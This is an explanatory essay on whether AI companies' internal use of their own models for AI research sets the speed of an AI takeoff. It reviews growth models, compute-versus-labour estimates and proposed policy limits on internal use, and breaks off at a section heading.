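# Internal use of AI for AI research as a driver of takeoff speed

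## Internal use, public release and the claim about what sets the pace

Companies that develop large AI models use these models to help develop the next ones. In *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with people from the leading companies, Toner, Beers and colleagues found that staff have models write code, monitor training runs and carry out experiments, often before the public can use the models. AI research, or AI R&D, covers all the work that produces better AI systems: ideas, code, data, experiments, training and evaluation. Internal use here means a developer's use of its own models for AI research.

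If AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones, progress could speed up without more staff or chips. This could shorten what forecasters call takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. On one view, the length of takeoff depends on the amount of internal use and has little to do with public release. If that is right, limits on internal use could slow takeoff while companies kept training and selling models.

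### How a company makes a model

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides research at a leading AI company into six phases and more than sixty tasks. O\*NET is the American government's database of occupations. Epoch AI used its own judgement to rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies the same six phases to the company's coding agents, which are models that can run programs and work through tasks with many steps.

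AI does least in the first phase, which is deciding what to work on, what to continue, and where to put chips and people. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals.

The next step is design, which turns a priority into a research idea and an engineering specification. Models now contribute to this step, within limits. In one Anthropic project, the agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

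Building means writing code and assembling datasets. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers used agents more for coding than for anything else. Data work is changing too. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one company employee reported using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. That was far more than one person could have made by hand.

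The fourth phase, "run", covers training and testing runs. Epoch AI splits it into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working and keeping the service to users stable. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to a single debugging setting, which would normally have taken a person two to three days.

Researchers then analyse the results. They routinely have one language model grade the output of another, at a scale no human staff could match. Finally, they share findings, status and decisions with one another. Some of that work may disappear because, as Epoch AI points out, AI systems with other ways of sharing results might never need to write a summary memo.

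OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote between January and August 2026. That measure counts tokens, the word fragments that models produce, so it would favour code because writing a program takes more tokens than stating a decision. The finding is still consistent with what both companies say about who sets direction. Toner and colleagues also attribute most of AI's present value to engineering work (implementing experiments, fixing bugs) and less to scientific work (forming hypotheses, choosing among ideas).

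### Training, use, release and autonomy

In public discussion, people often confuse four things a company can do with a model: train it, run it, use it internally and release it publicly. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A trained model does nothing until somebody runs it. Internal use means that the company's own staff run it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Public release means making the model available to customers or publishing its weights for anyone to download.

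The gap between internal use and release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

Autonomy is separate from the amount of internal use and depends on an AI's permissions. Stix and colleagues distinguish permission to read a company's code and data, permission to write new material, and permission to execute, for example by merging code into the company's software without a human check. A company could use a thousand agents heavily but give them little autonomy by having an engineer approve every change, or it could give a single agent a lot of autonomy by letting it use a computing cluster freely. Most worries about losing control of AI are about permissions, whereas the claim about takeoff speed is about how much research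 gets done. But requiring approval for every change also limits how much agents can achieve. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude produces so much code.

### Three research uses for a chip

AI research consumes computing power in three ways. Training compute goes into the final run that produces the model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs and tests, most of which never touch a product. Research inference compute pays for running finished models as research workers. A company also needs chips to serve its customers, and all four uses compete. Take an invented company with 100,000 chips:

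| Use | Chips | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 50,000 | Answer the public's requests |
| Final training | 5,000 | Produce the next model |
| Experiments | 40,000 | Try out ideas at smaller scale |
| Research inference | 5,000 | Run agents that write code and plan tests |

Suppose each chip costs $10,000 a year to run, and researchers' salaries and data cost another $500 million. The 50,000 research chips cost $500 million, so research spending comes to $1 billion. Research inference accounts for $50 million of that, so the research inference share, the fraction of research spending that goes to running AI workers, is 5 percent.

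The small figure for final training is realistic. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI put only about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute into final training runs. They found no data on the share used for research inference, which is the most direct measure of how much internal use a company pays for. The boundary between training and inference is also blurry in places. For example, when a model grades another model's answers during training, the chips are running inference as part of a training run.

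The example also shows why more internal use doesn't necessarily lead to proportionally more progress. If the company doubles the number of chips running its agents to 10,000 by taking 5,000 from experiments, it gets twice as many proposals but has fewer chips to test them on.

### From Good's machine to the company's own models

In 1965, the early computer scientist I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form, writing that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument did not depend on who owned the machine or how many chips it had. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects more than two dozen later formulations, many from economists who asked how such a loop would affect growth.

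Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to describe takeoff formally, and it made computing power central. In 2025, Stix and colleagues considered how takeoff might happen inside an AI company. Citing Davidson, they suggested that a developer might expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They argued that this prospect might lead a company to keep its best models to itself, since selling access would also help its rivals. Their recommendations concern oversight, access and transparency. The claim that limiting internal use could set the pace of AI progress goes further than those recommendations.

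Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in incompatible ways. A research note published by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, lists Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk among those who apply the term to any feedback from models' abilities to the making of better models. Others require feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, though Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by the loosest definition but has not begun by the strictest, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is happening. Terms in the technical literature vary too. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement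 in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" applied to very different goals, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the phrase as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a closely related threshold. According to the paper, progress becomes self-amplifying when a gain in research ability raises productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next gain, and this does not happen at any particular level of intelligence.

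An intelligence explosion is a more dramatic outcome. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. (Cunningham and colleagues keep the term for the mathematical case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time.) Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation may not cause one if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short. Epoch AI observes that an explosion could also start well before automation is complete.

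### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the claim about internal use comes to this:

1. Better models do more research. As models improve, they take on more research tasks and do them faster.
2. More research yields better models. It raises algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability.
3. The loop closes inside the company. A developer can put each new model to work on the next one before any release.
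4. Therefore the amount of internal use governs the speed of progress.

Chan and colleagues describe the first two as a single mechanism in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the enlarged workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it again. They concentrate on software because a company can redeploy an improved model almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture. They estimate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

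Premise 1 is the easiest to test, because experimenters can give models research tasks and companies can count what their staff delegate to them. It is harder to tell whether models are taking over the work that limits progress or the work that was easiest to hand over.

Economists have concentrated on premise 2, and Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could make it false. Each further improvement may take more effort than the last. A shortage of chips for experiments or data for training may limit progress. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest. Finally, some processes are slow however many agents are waiting for the result, such as a training run, which can last three months or more. Growth models express the balance between the loop and these frictions as an equation, and the dispute is then over which numbers to use.

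Premise 3 is well supported on timing, as the history of GPT-4 illustrates. But a loop that closes before release might still depend on revenue from released models. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second, economic loop in which better models bring in revenue, which buys the chips and data that make the next models better. The invented company could not have run 50,000 research chips for long without the customers in the first row of its table, unless investors were willing to pay.

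The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises, because all three could be true while internal use is one contributor among several. For internal use to *govern* the pace, progress would have to change a lot when a company uses its models more or less and everything else stays the same. If the company stopped using its 5,000 research inference chips to run models, its researchers might slow down drastically, or they might use the chips for experiments and lose rather little. Evidence that companies use their models heavily doesn't show which of these would happen.

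At the workshop that Toner and colleagues report, experts with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress towards high degrees of automation and the other expecting an early plateau. More data may not resolve the disagreement, because each camp interprets new evidence using its own assumptions about how AI research works.

The policy conclusion is that governments or companies could slow a takeoff by limiting internal use, without restricting training or public products. A related proposal, called pacing, is to deliberately slow AI progress or limit its speed. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes thresholds for the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move chips and talent to other work, such as serving users and developing new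 applications. IFP notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for the US government to build the capacity to do something like this.

In the invented company, such a rule would move the 5,000 research inference chips, and perhaps some of the experimental ones, to the customers' row. That would slow the company only if the fourth statement is right or nearly right. Regulators would also have to distinguish internal use from the training that is meant to continue, even though the same agents write code for both.

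## Growth models of AI labour in AI research

Whether internal use governs the pace of AI progress depends partly on how much extra progress comes from extra research labour. Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researcher productivity. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. Doubling the research staff doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

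Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays constant and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances. With β = 0.5, it halves when A quadruples. Steady exponential progress therefore requires an ever-growing number of researchers. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that, in Jones's account, better technology let the population grow, and the larger population kept progress going.

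### Letting AI supply the labour

A company that can run models as researchers doesn't have to hire people to get more labour. Let C be its total computing power and s the share of it that runs AI researchers. If A measures how much research each chip can do, the amount of AI labour is

L = s C A

In the invented company s is 5 percent. (Its research inference share, which is measured in spending and not in chips, is the same only by coincidence.) Putting AI labour into Jones's equation gives

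dA/dt = δ (sC)^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate of δ (sC)^λ A^(λ−β). A higher A now has two effects. It makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers the exponent by β, and it makes every chip a more productive researcher, which raises the exponent by λ. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, with no new chips and no new staff. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, progress gradually fades.

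Chan and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. On a path of steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2 by Chan and colleagues' definition and 1.25 by Ord's. Both equal 1 when λ = β, but their values are otherwise not comparable.

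The step L = sCA fits best when A measures how efficiently a company can run its models, because halving the compute needed to run a model gives twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. More efficient training gives better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues get the same equation for this case only by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. Ord points out that a model in which only running efficiency improves describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. It may still be useful as a lower bound, since companies could also make their AI researchers smarter.

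To estimate how fast the loop could run after full automation, Chan and colleagues used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of historical estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of A takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. All the doublings together take about 19 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. A λ of 1.40 is itself odd, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, and λ is normally at or below 1 in models of this kind.

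### Three limits on AI labour

A regulator could limit the share of chips that run AI researchers, the total AI labour, or the fraction of research tasks that AI may do. The table shows how each limit would affect a company in which AI starts out doing all the research it is allowed to do, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Without limits, the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The figures follow from the equation and are only illustrative.

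| Limit | Months for 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Share of chips cut to a tenth | 38 | 19 | 8 |
| AI labour held at its starting amount | 14 | 29 | 68 |
| People keep a tenth of the tasks, so research output can rise at most tenfold | 12 | 9 | 21 |

A cap on the share multiplies the speed of progress by a constant. With λ = 0.5, running a tenth as many chips divides the speed by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Progress still accelerates, because each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last. But ten doublings take about 16 years with the cap, compared with about 5 without it. The size of the slowdown depends heavily on λ. The same cap would slow progress by a factor of 10 at λ = 1 but only 1.6 at λ = 0.2.

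The factor of 3.2 also applies only if AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, losing AI labour slows a company less. If AI and human labour are equal in amount and simply add up, a tenfold cut in AI labour reduces total labour by 45 percent and the speed of progress by about 26 percent. The same rule would have a larger effect later, when AI does more of the work.

Holding the total amount of AI labour constant stops the feedback loop. Better models no longer bring more research, so the equation reverts to the constant-staff version, in which progress slows. But labour is chips multiplied by efficiency, so the permitted number of chips would have to shrink as models improved. The hypothetical company could run 5,000 research chips at first, 2,500 after efficiency doubled and 1,250 after it doubled again. A rule that fixed the number at 5,000 would be a cap on the share,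 and progress would still accelerate. Someone would also have to measure efficiency repeatedly, and the company would have a reason to understate it.

If AI can do only some of the tasks in a research project, the remaining tasks limit the speed-up. For example, suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work. If the other 10 days of work must happen in sequence and at human speed, the project still takes at least 10 days, so the speed-up is at most tenfold. In general, if AI can do a fraction f of the work, the maximum speed-up is 1/(1−f), which is twofold when f is 50 percent and a hundredfold when f is 99 percent.

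Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arrives at the same formula in a model where people can work side by side. As AI takes over tasks, the company moves its staff to the ones that are left. With a tenth of the tasks left, each gets ten times as many people, so the company can do at most ten times as much research. (The last row of the table uses this version. At λ = 0.5, ten times the research makes progress only about 3.2 times faster.)

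This holds only if no task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tadepalli's general ceiling is 1/(1−f) raised to the power 1/(1−σ), which reduces to the simple formula at σ = 0. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, reserving a tenth of the tasks for people would let research output rise by a factor of about 370. The same rule could therefore be a tight limit or hardly any limit, depending on σ, and economists have taken their values for σ mostly from other parts of the economy.

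Even a low ceiling might not make progress manageable. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

### When the human share keeps shrinking

If a rule fixes the fraction of research tasks that AI may do, acceleration eventually stops, because the same number of people must do the remaining tasks while ideas get harder to find. Without such a rule, AI would probably keep taking over more tasks, and Tadepalli shows that acceleration can continue in that case even if research is never fully automated.

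The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough, and the running cost of AI labour must also fall fast enough. Progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. If only running costs fall, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If AI learns new tasks but its running costs don't fall, the company spreads the same chips over more work and gains no labour.

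Tadepalli separates the two because Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Taken literally, it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Its model covers several research sectors and lets higher output pay for further research.

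Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the research. A more robust finding is that the condition on running costs is usually the tighter of the two, as it was in 80 percent of the simulations.

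At the central estimates, efficiency gains are only just large enough to sustain acceleration. In the model, a policy that lowered the return on efficiency research by about 6 percent would prevent acceleration, however fast AI learned new tasks. But the techniques that make research agents cheaper to run also make products cheaper to serve, so a limit on efficiency would affect customers too. The argument for limiting internal use is that it would not affect them.

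### A threshold for research productivity

Jones's equation does not explain how better algorithms turn into more research. Cunningham and colleagues break this step into parts that companies could measure. Their condition uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. For self-sustaining acceleration, the product of three must exceed 1:

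(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first factor is λ/β in Jones's notation. The second is how much more research gets done when models improve, and the third is how much models improve when algorithms improve. Chan and colleagues' condition is the special case in which the second and third factors multiply to 1, so doubling efficiency doubles the effective workforce.

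Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI ranks models by their benchmark results. Judging by past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the index, which makes the third factor 6.5. The second factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

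The gain over the past two years appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 percent per point over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

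Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average was probably below 9 percent. But that average covers a period when the benefit of each new model was probably growing, so the latest points may have been worth much more than the first. Chan and colleagues, who cite this calibration, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The result is also sensitive to the first factor. Some estimates put algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that were right and everything else stayed the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But research inputs may also have grown more than threefold a year recently, which would push the threshold back up.

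### What share of spending would cross it

Cunningham and colleagues propose another way to estimate the response of research effort to capability, using the company's own budget. They model AI labour as research inference compute multiplied by capability to the power γ, where γ measures the value of better models relative to more of them. If a company divides its research budget in the most cost-effective way, the response equals γ times the share of that budget spent on inference. They put γ between about 0.15 and 0.3, but don't calculate the response because they lack data on the share.

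The paper's numbers do, however, imply a share at which acceleration would become self-sustaining, though the paper does not derive it. The response has to reach about 0.15, so the share has to be about 0.15 divided by γ. At γ = 0.3, that is about half of all research spending. At γ = 0.15, it is slightly more than the whole budget, so no company could reach it. The invented company, with a share of 5 percent, would gain at most 1.5 percent in research effort per index point, a tenth of what the condition requires.

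The calculation reuses the values of 1 and 6.5 from the calibration. It also assumes that companies minimise costs, that doubling every input doubles research effort, and that γ stays the same as models improve. The estimate of γ is weak because it combines results from two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

The budget method also fits poorly with the survey. If each point brought 9 percent, the research inference share would have to be between 30 and 60 percent. Yet Cunningham and colleagues think this share is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. The staff may have overstated their uplift, γ may be higher than the estimates suggest, or companies may run fewer agents than would be worthwhile. Publishing the share would considerably narrow down the possible explanations.

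Even at γ = 0.3, a legal cap on AI labour at half of research spending would not be safe. The share of its budget that a company spends on AI labour shows how much it gains from that labour only if the company chooses the share freely. If a cap held the share below the level the company preferred, an extra dollar of AI labour would be worth more to it than a dollar of anything else, and its feedback loop would be stronger than γ times the share. This agrees with the simpler model, in which a cap on the share slows progress but does not stop it from accelerating.

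The 15 percent threshold doesn't count the benefit described by L = sCA, that better algorithms let the same chips run more agents. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add this benefit as a second loop, which could make a company's acceleration self-sustaining even if the first loop were too weak to do so alone.

### How long each cycle takes

The differential equations assume that each improvement immediately speeds up work on the next. But a company must train, test and install a better model before the model can contribute to research. Ord calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote, meaning a date by which capability would exceed every finite level.

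Each cycle adds only a finite amount to A, so for A to reach infinity by a given date, a company would have to complete infinitely many cycles before then. The time per cycle must therefore approach zero fast enough that the total time is finite. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all the cycles together take four years. If the cycles take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote, no matter how much each cycle adds. When the total time is finite, A reaches infinity even if each cycle adds the same small amount.

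Ord considers it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. Chan and colleagues' worked example illustrates the difficulty, because each doubling of efficiency from the third onwards takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Each new model could still be a bigger improvement than the last, so growth could be extremely fast, but it would not follow the equation's curve.

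Ord finds it plausible that growth will instead accelerate as AI takes over research and the cycle shortens from human speed towards machine speed. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a new exponential rate, much faster than the old one, until capability approaches some limit and levels off.

Internal use can also shorten generation time, regardless of the number of AI workers. If a company could use a model in its own research only after releasing it, a delay before release as long as GPT-4's could add half a year to every cycle. Requiring safety tests before internal use would also lengthen the cycle, though perhaps by less. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

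### A reproduction number for improvements

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* builds this delay into a model whose central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic. Under ideal conditions, a small gain in capability would raise later research productivity by an amount a. Only a fraction χ of this increase gets through review, testing, training and deployment into the next system. The paper calls this fraction operational closure. Dividing χa by the rate at which research gets harder gives the reproduction number. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

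More chips or staff speed up progress in this model without changing the reproduction number, much as the share s affects speed but not acceleration in the Jones version. But if human reviewers cannot keep up, χ falls, and the reproduction number could drop below 1 even while the company runs as many agents as before. Requiring human approval might therefore do more to prevent self-sustaining acceleration than capping chips. The amount of human involvement does not by itself determine χ, however, since efficient reviewers can keep it high and a fully autonomous system has a low χ if its work keeps failing its tests.

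The cycle time limits how quickly gains can compound. A gain can multiply by the reproduction number at most once per cycle, no matter how many chips a company adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a gain grows at most 2.25-fold in a year if the cycle takes six months, and at most 1.5-fold if it takes a year.

Feedback can also shorten a takeoff without making acceleration self-sustaining. The paper simulates the time between a threshold for broad competence and one for far greater performance. This takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with feedback too weak ever to push the reproduction number above 1, and 12 years with feedback that briefly pushes it above 1. The parameters are invented, so the relative durations matter more than the absolute ones. Internal use could therefore speed up progress even if companies are below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, as in Cunningham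 and colleagues' estimate of 9 percent.

The model can also include several developers. Suppose that each of two laboratories turns a gain into 0.7 of a further gain for itself and 0.4 for the other, through published methods or shared tools. Together they are self-amplifying, though neither would be alone, because each gain leads to 1.1 more. In one of the paper's scenarios, three developers that share a lot get from the first threshold to the second in 2.8 years, although each turns a gain into less than one further gain for itself. Three laboratories that are more secretive take 6.1 years, even though they put in more research effort. These numbers are also invented. But if transfers like these are strong, a limit on one company's internal use would leave much of the feedback loop intact, and what companies release would affect the pace after all.

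### Larger workforces and missing inputs

Nearly all these results extrapolate from a world with thousands of researchers to one with the equivalent of millions. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard equation cannot support this extrapolation. With a constant λ, doubling a workforce of any size speeds up progress by the same proportion, which would imply that enough engineers could double a factory's productivity within ten minutes. In practice, engineers have to find, implement and test an improvement before they can build on it, and their tools limit how many can usefully work at once.

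The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how fast this limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises too slowly, automation brings faster growth but no lasting acceleration. Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast it rises. The limit could make a large difference to the effect of a cap on the share of chips, because a company that already had more agents than it could coordinate might lose very little from a tenfold cut.

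Some economists also doubt the form of the equation. The forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* suggests that people who study AI risk have relied too much on Jones's family of models, partly by accident. The usual evidence that ideas get harder to find is that companies need more and more researchers to keep improving a given product. But when a product becomes too difficult to improve, companies may switch to a new one with more room for improvement, so innovation as a whole might not be getting harder in the way that β implies. The same could be true of AI research if a new type of model offers easy gains just as the old type runs out of them.

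Better measurements would help, but no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth has a vertical asymptote, because in Ord's analysis that depends on how A behaves at every future level. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which early acceleration might not last. Suppose that AI is good at speeding up the low-level programs that run on chips, and that these programs already reach half of their maximum efficiency. Progress could accelerate for a while, but AI could at most double their efficiency, and the acceleration would end unless AI learned to improve something else.

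The AI version of Jones's equation and Tadepalli's model both leave out experimental compute, which is their most important omission when assessing a limit on internal use. They therefore count chips that stop running agents as lost to research, although a company could move those chips to experiments. How much its research would slow depends on how well experiments can replace labour, which the equations take as given.

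## Statistical estimates of whether compute or labour limits progress

If a company's agents already propose more experiments than its chips can run, extra agents will add little. Whether a limit on AI research labour would still matter depends on how well labour can replace experimental compute, and on whether the limit stops AI labour from growing or cuts it below its present level.

### What a cap costs when chips are scarce

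Economists often describe this trade-off with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant. If K is experimental compute and L is research labour, research output is

F = [w K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight w describes how much compute matters relative to labour. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute, not between research tasks. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and output hits a ceiling when only one of them grows. Above 1, they are substitutes, and there is no ceiling.

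Suppose that the weights are equal, that AI supplies all the labour, and that compute, labour and output all equal 1 today.

| Change from today | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour, same compute | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| A tenth of the labour, same compute | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Same labour, ten times the compute | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Ten times as much of both | 10 | 10 |

If σ is 0.5, ten times as much labour less than doubles output, and no amount of labour could more than double it. A cap that only stopped AI labour from growing would therefore slow progress little. But a tenfold cut in labour would leave just 18 percent of today's output, because researchers would be the scarce input and spare chips could not make up for them. If σ is 2, the cap slows progress more, because it rules out the 4.3-fold gain from ten times as much labour, and the tenfold cut does less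 damage, because it leaves 43 percent of output. A regulator who thinks compute is the bottleneck should therefore expect a freeze on AI labour to slow progress only a little and a large cut to slow it a lot.

This holds only while compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly tenfold in two years. If a company's experimental compute grew tenfold while its labour stayed frozen, its output would rise 1.8-fold at σ = 0.5 and 4.3-fold at σ = 2, compared with tenfold if labour had grown tenfold too. A freeze could therefore barely reduce output at first but reduce it a great deal two years later, with the largest eventual loss where labour and compute are hardest to substitute for each other.

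The company could also move chips from agents to experiments, but this would help only a little. If the hypothetical company with 100,000 chips cut its research inference chips from 5,000 to 500 and gave the other 4,500 to experiments, its experimental compute would rise by 11 percent, from 40,000 chips to 44,500. If AI did all the labour, output would still fall to 18 percent of its old level at σ = 0.5 and to 47 percent at σ = 2. If people did half the labour, output would fall to 74 percent at σ = 0.5 and to 81 percent at σ = 2.

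### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research. They assembled 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how strongly companies' mix of compute and staff followed relative prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If wages double relative to compute, the company uses four times as much compute per employee at σ = 2 but only 1.4 times as much at σ = 0.5. With raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

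But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the ones they plan to build. To account for this, Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its leading models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

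The two versions give opposite answers because they differ on whether compute became cheaper or more expensive relative to wages. The price of a unit of compute fell sharply relative to wages over the decade, and companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of their spending. Companies do this when they can substitute a cheap input for an expensive one. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. If the price of compute falls tenfold while the leading training run becomes a hundred times larger, an experiment of that size costs ten times as much. Measured by the price of such an experiment, companies spent a growing share of their money on an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that staff could not replace it.

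The choice of version matters a great deal for whether AI research could accelerate without limit on a fixed stock of chips. In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, if σ is above 1, unlimited acceleration requires λ to exceed β, as in the growth models without experimental compute. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips eventually caps research effort, and acceleration continues only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have caused such an acceleration without AI.

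The data cannot settle the matter. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. But the number of near-frontier experiments is proportional to this ratio, so they in effect assumed that the number never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the equation's close fit, which accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the data, is less impressive than it looks.

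Headcounts came from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from product and operations staff, and many of the wages came from job postings and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using only the years since 2020, then excluding 2024, then using only DeepMind, and the estimates from the two versions stayed on opposite sides of 1 each time. But when they changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate for raw compute fell to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar to the others, but it is below the threshold of 1, though only by about one standard error.

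Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the version that uses raw compute and the one that accounts for the size of training runs. The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for size should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed drastically. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. The analysis also assumes that AI did none of the research labour before 2025. It therefore measures how well human researchers could replace compute, and AI agents may be better or worse than humans at progressing with fewer experiments.

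### How companies divide their research compute

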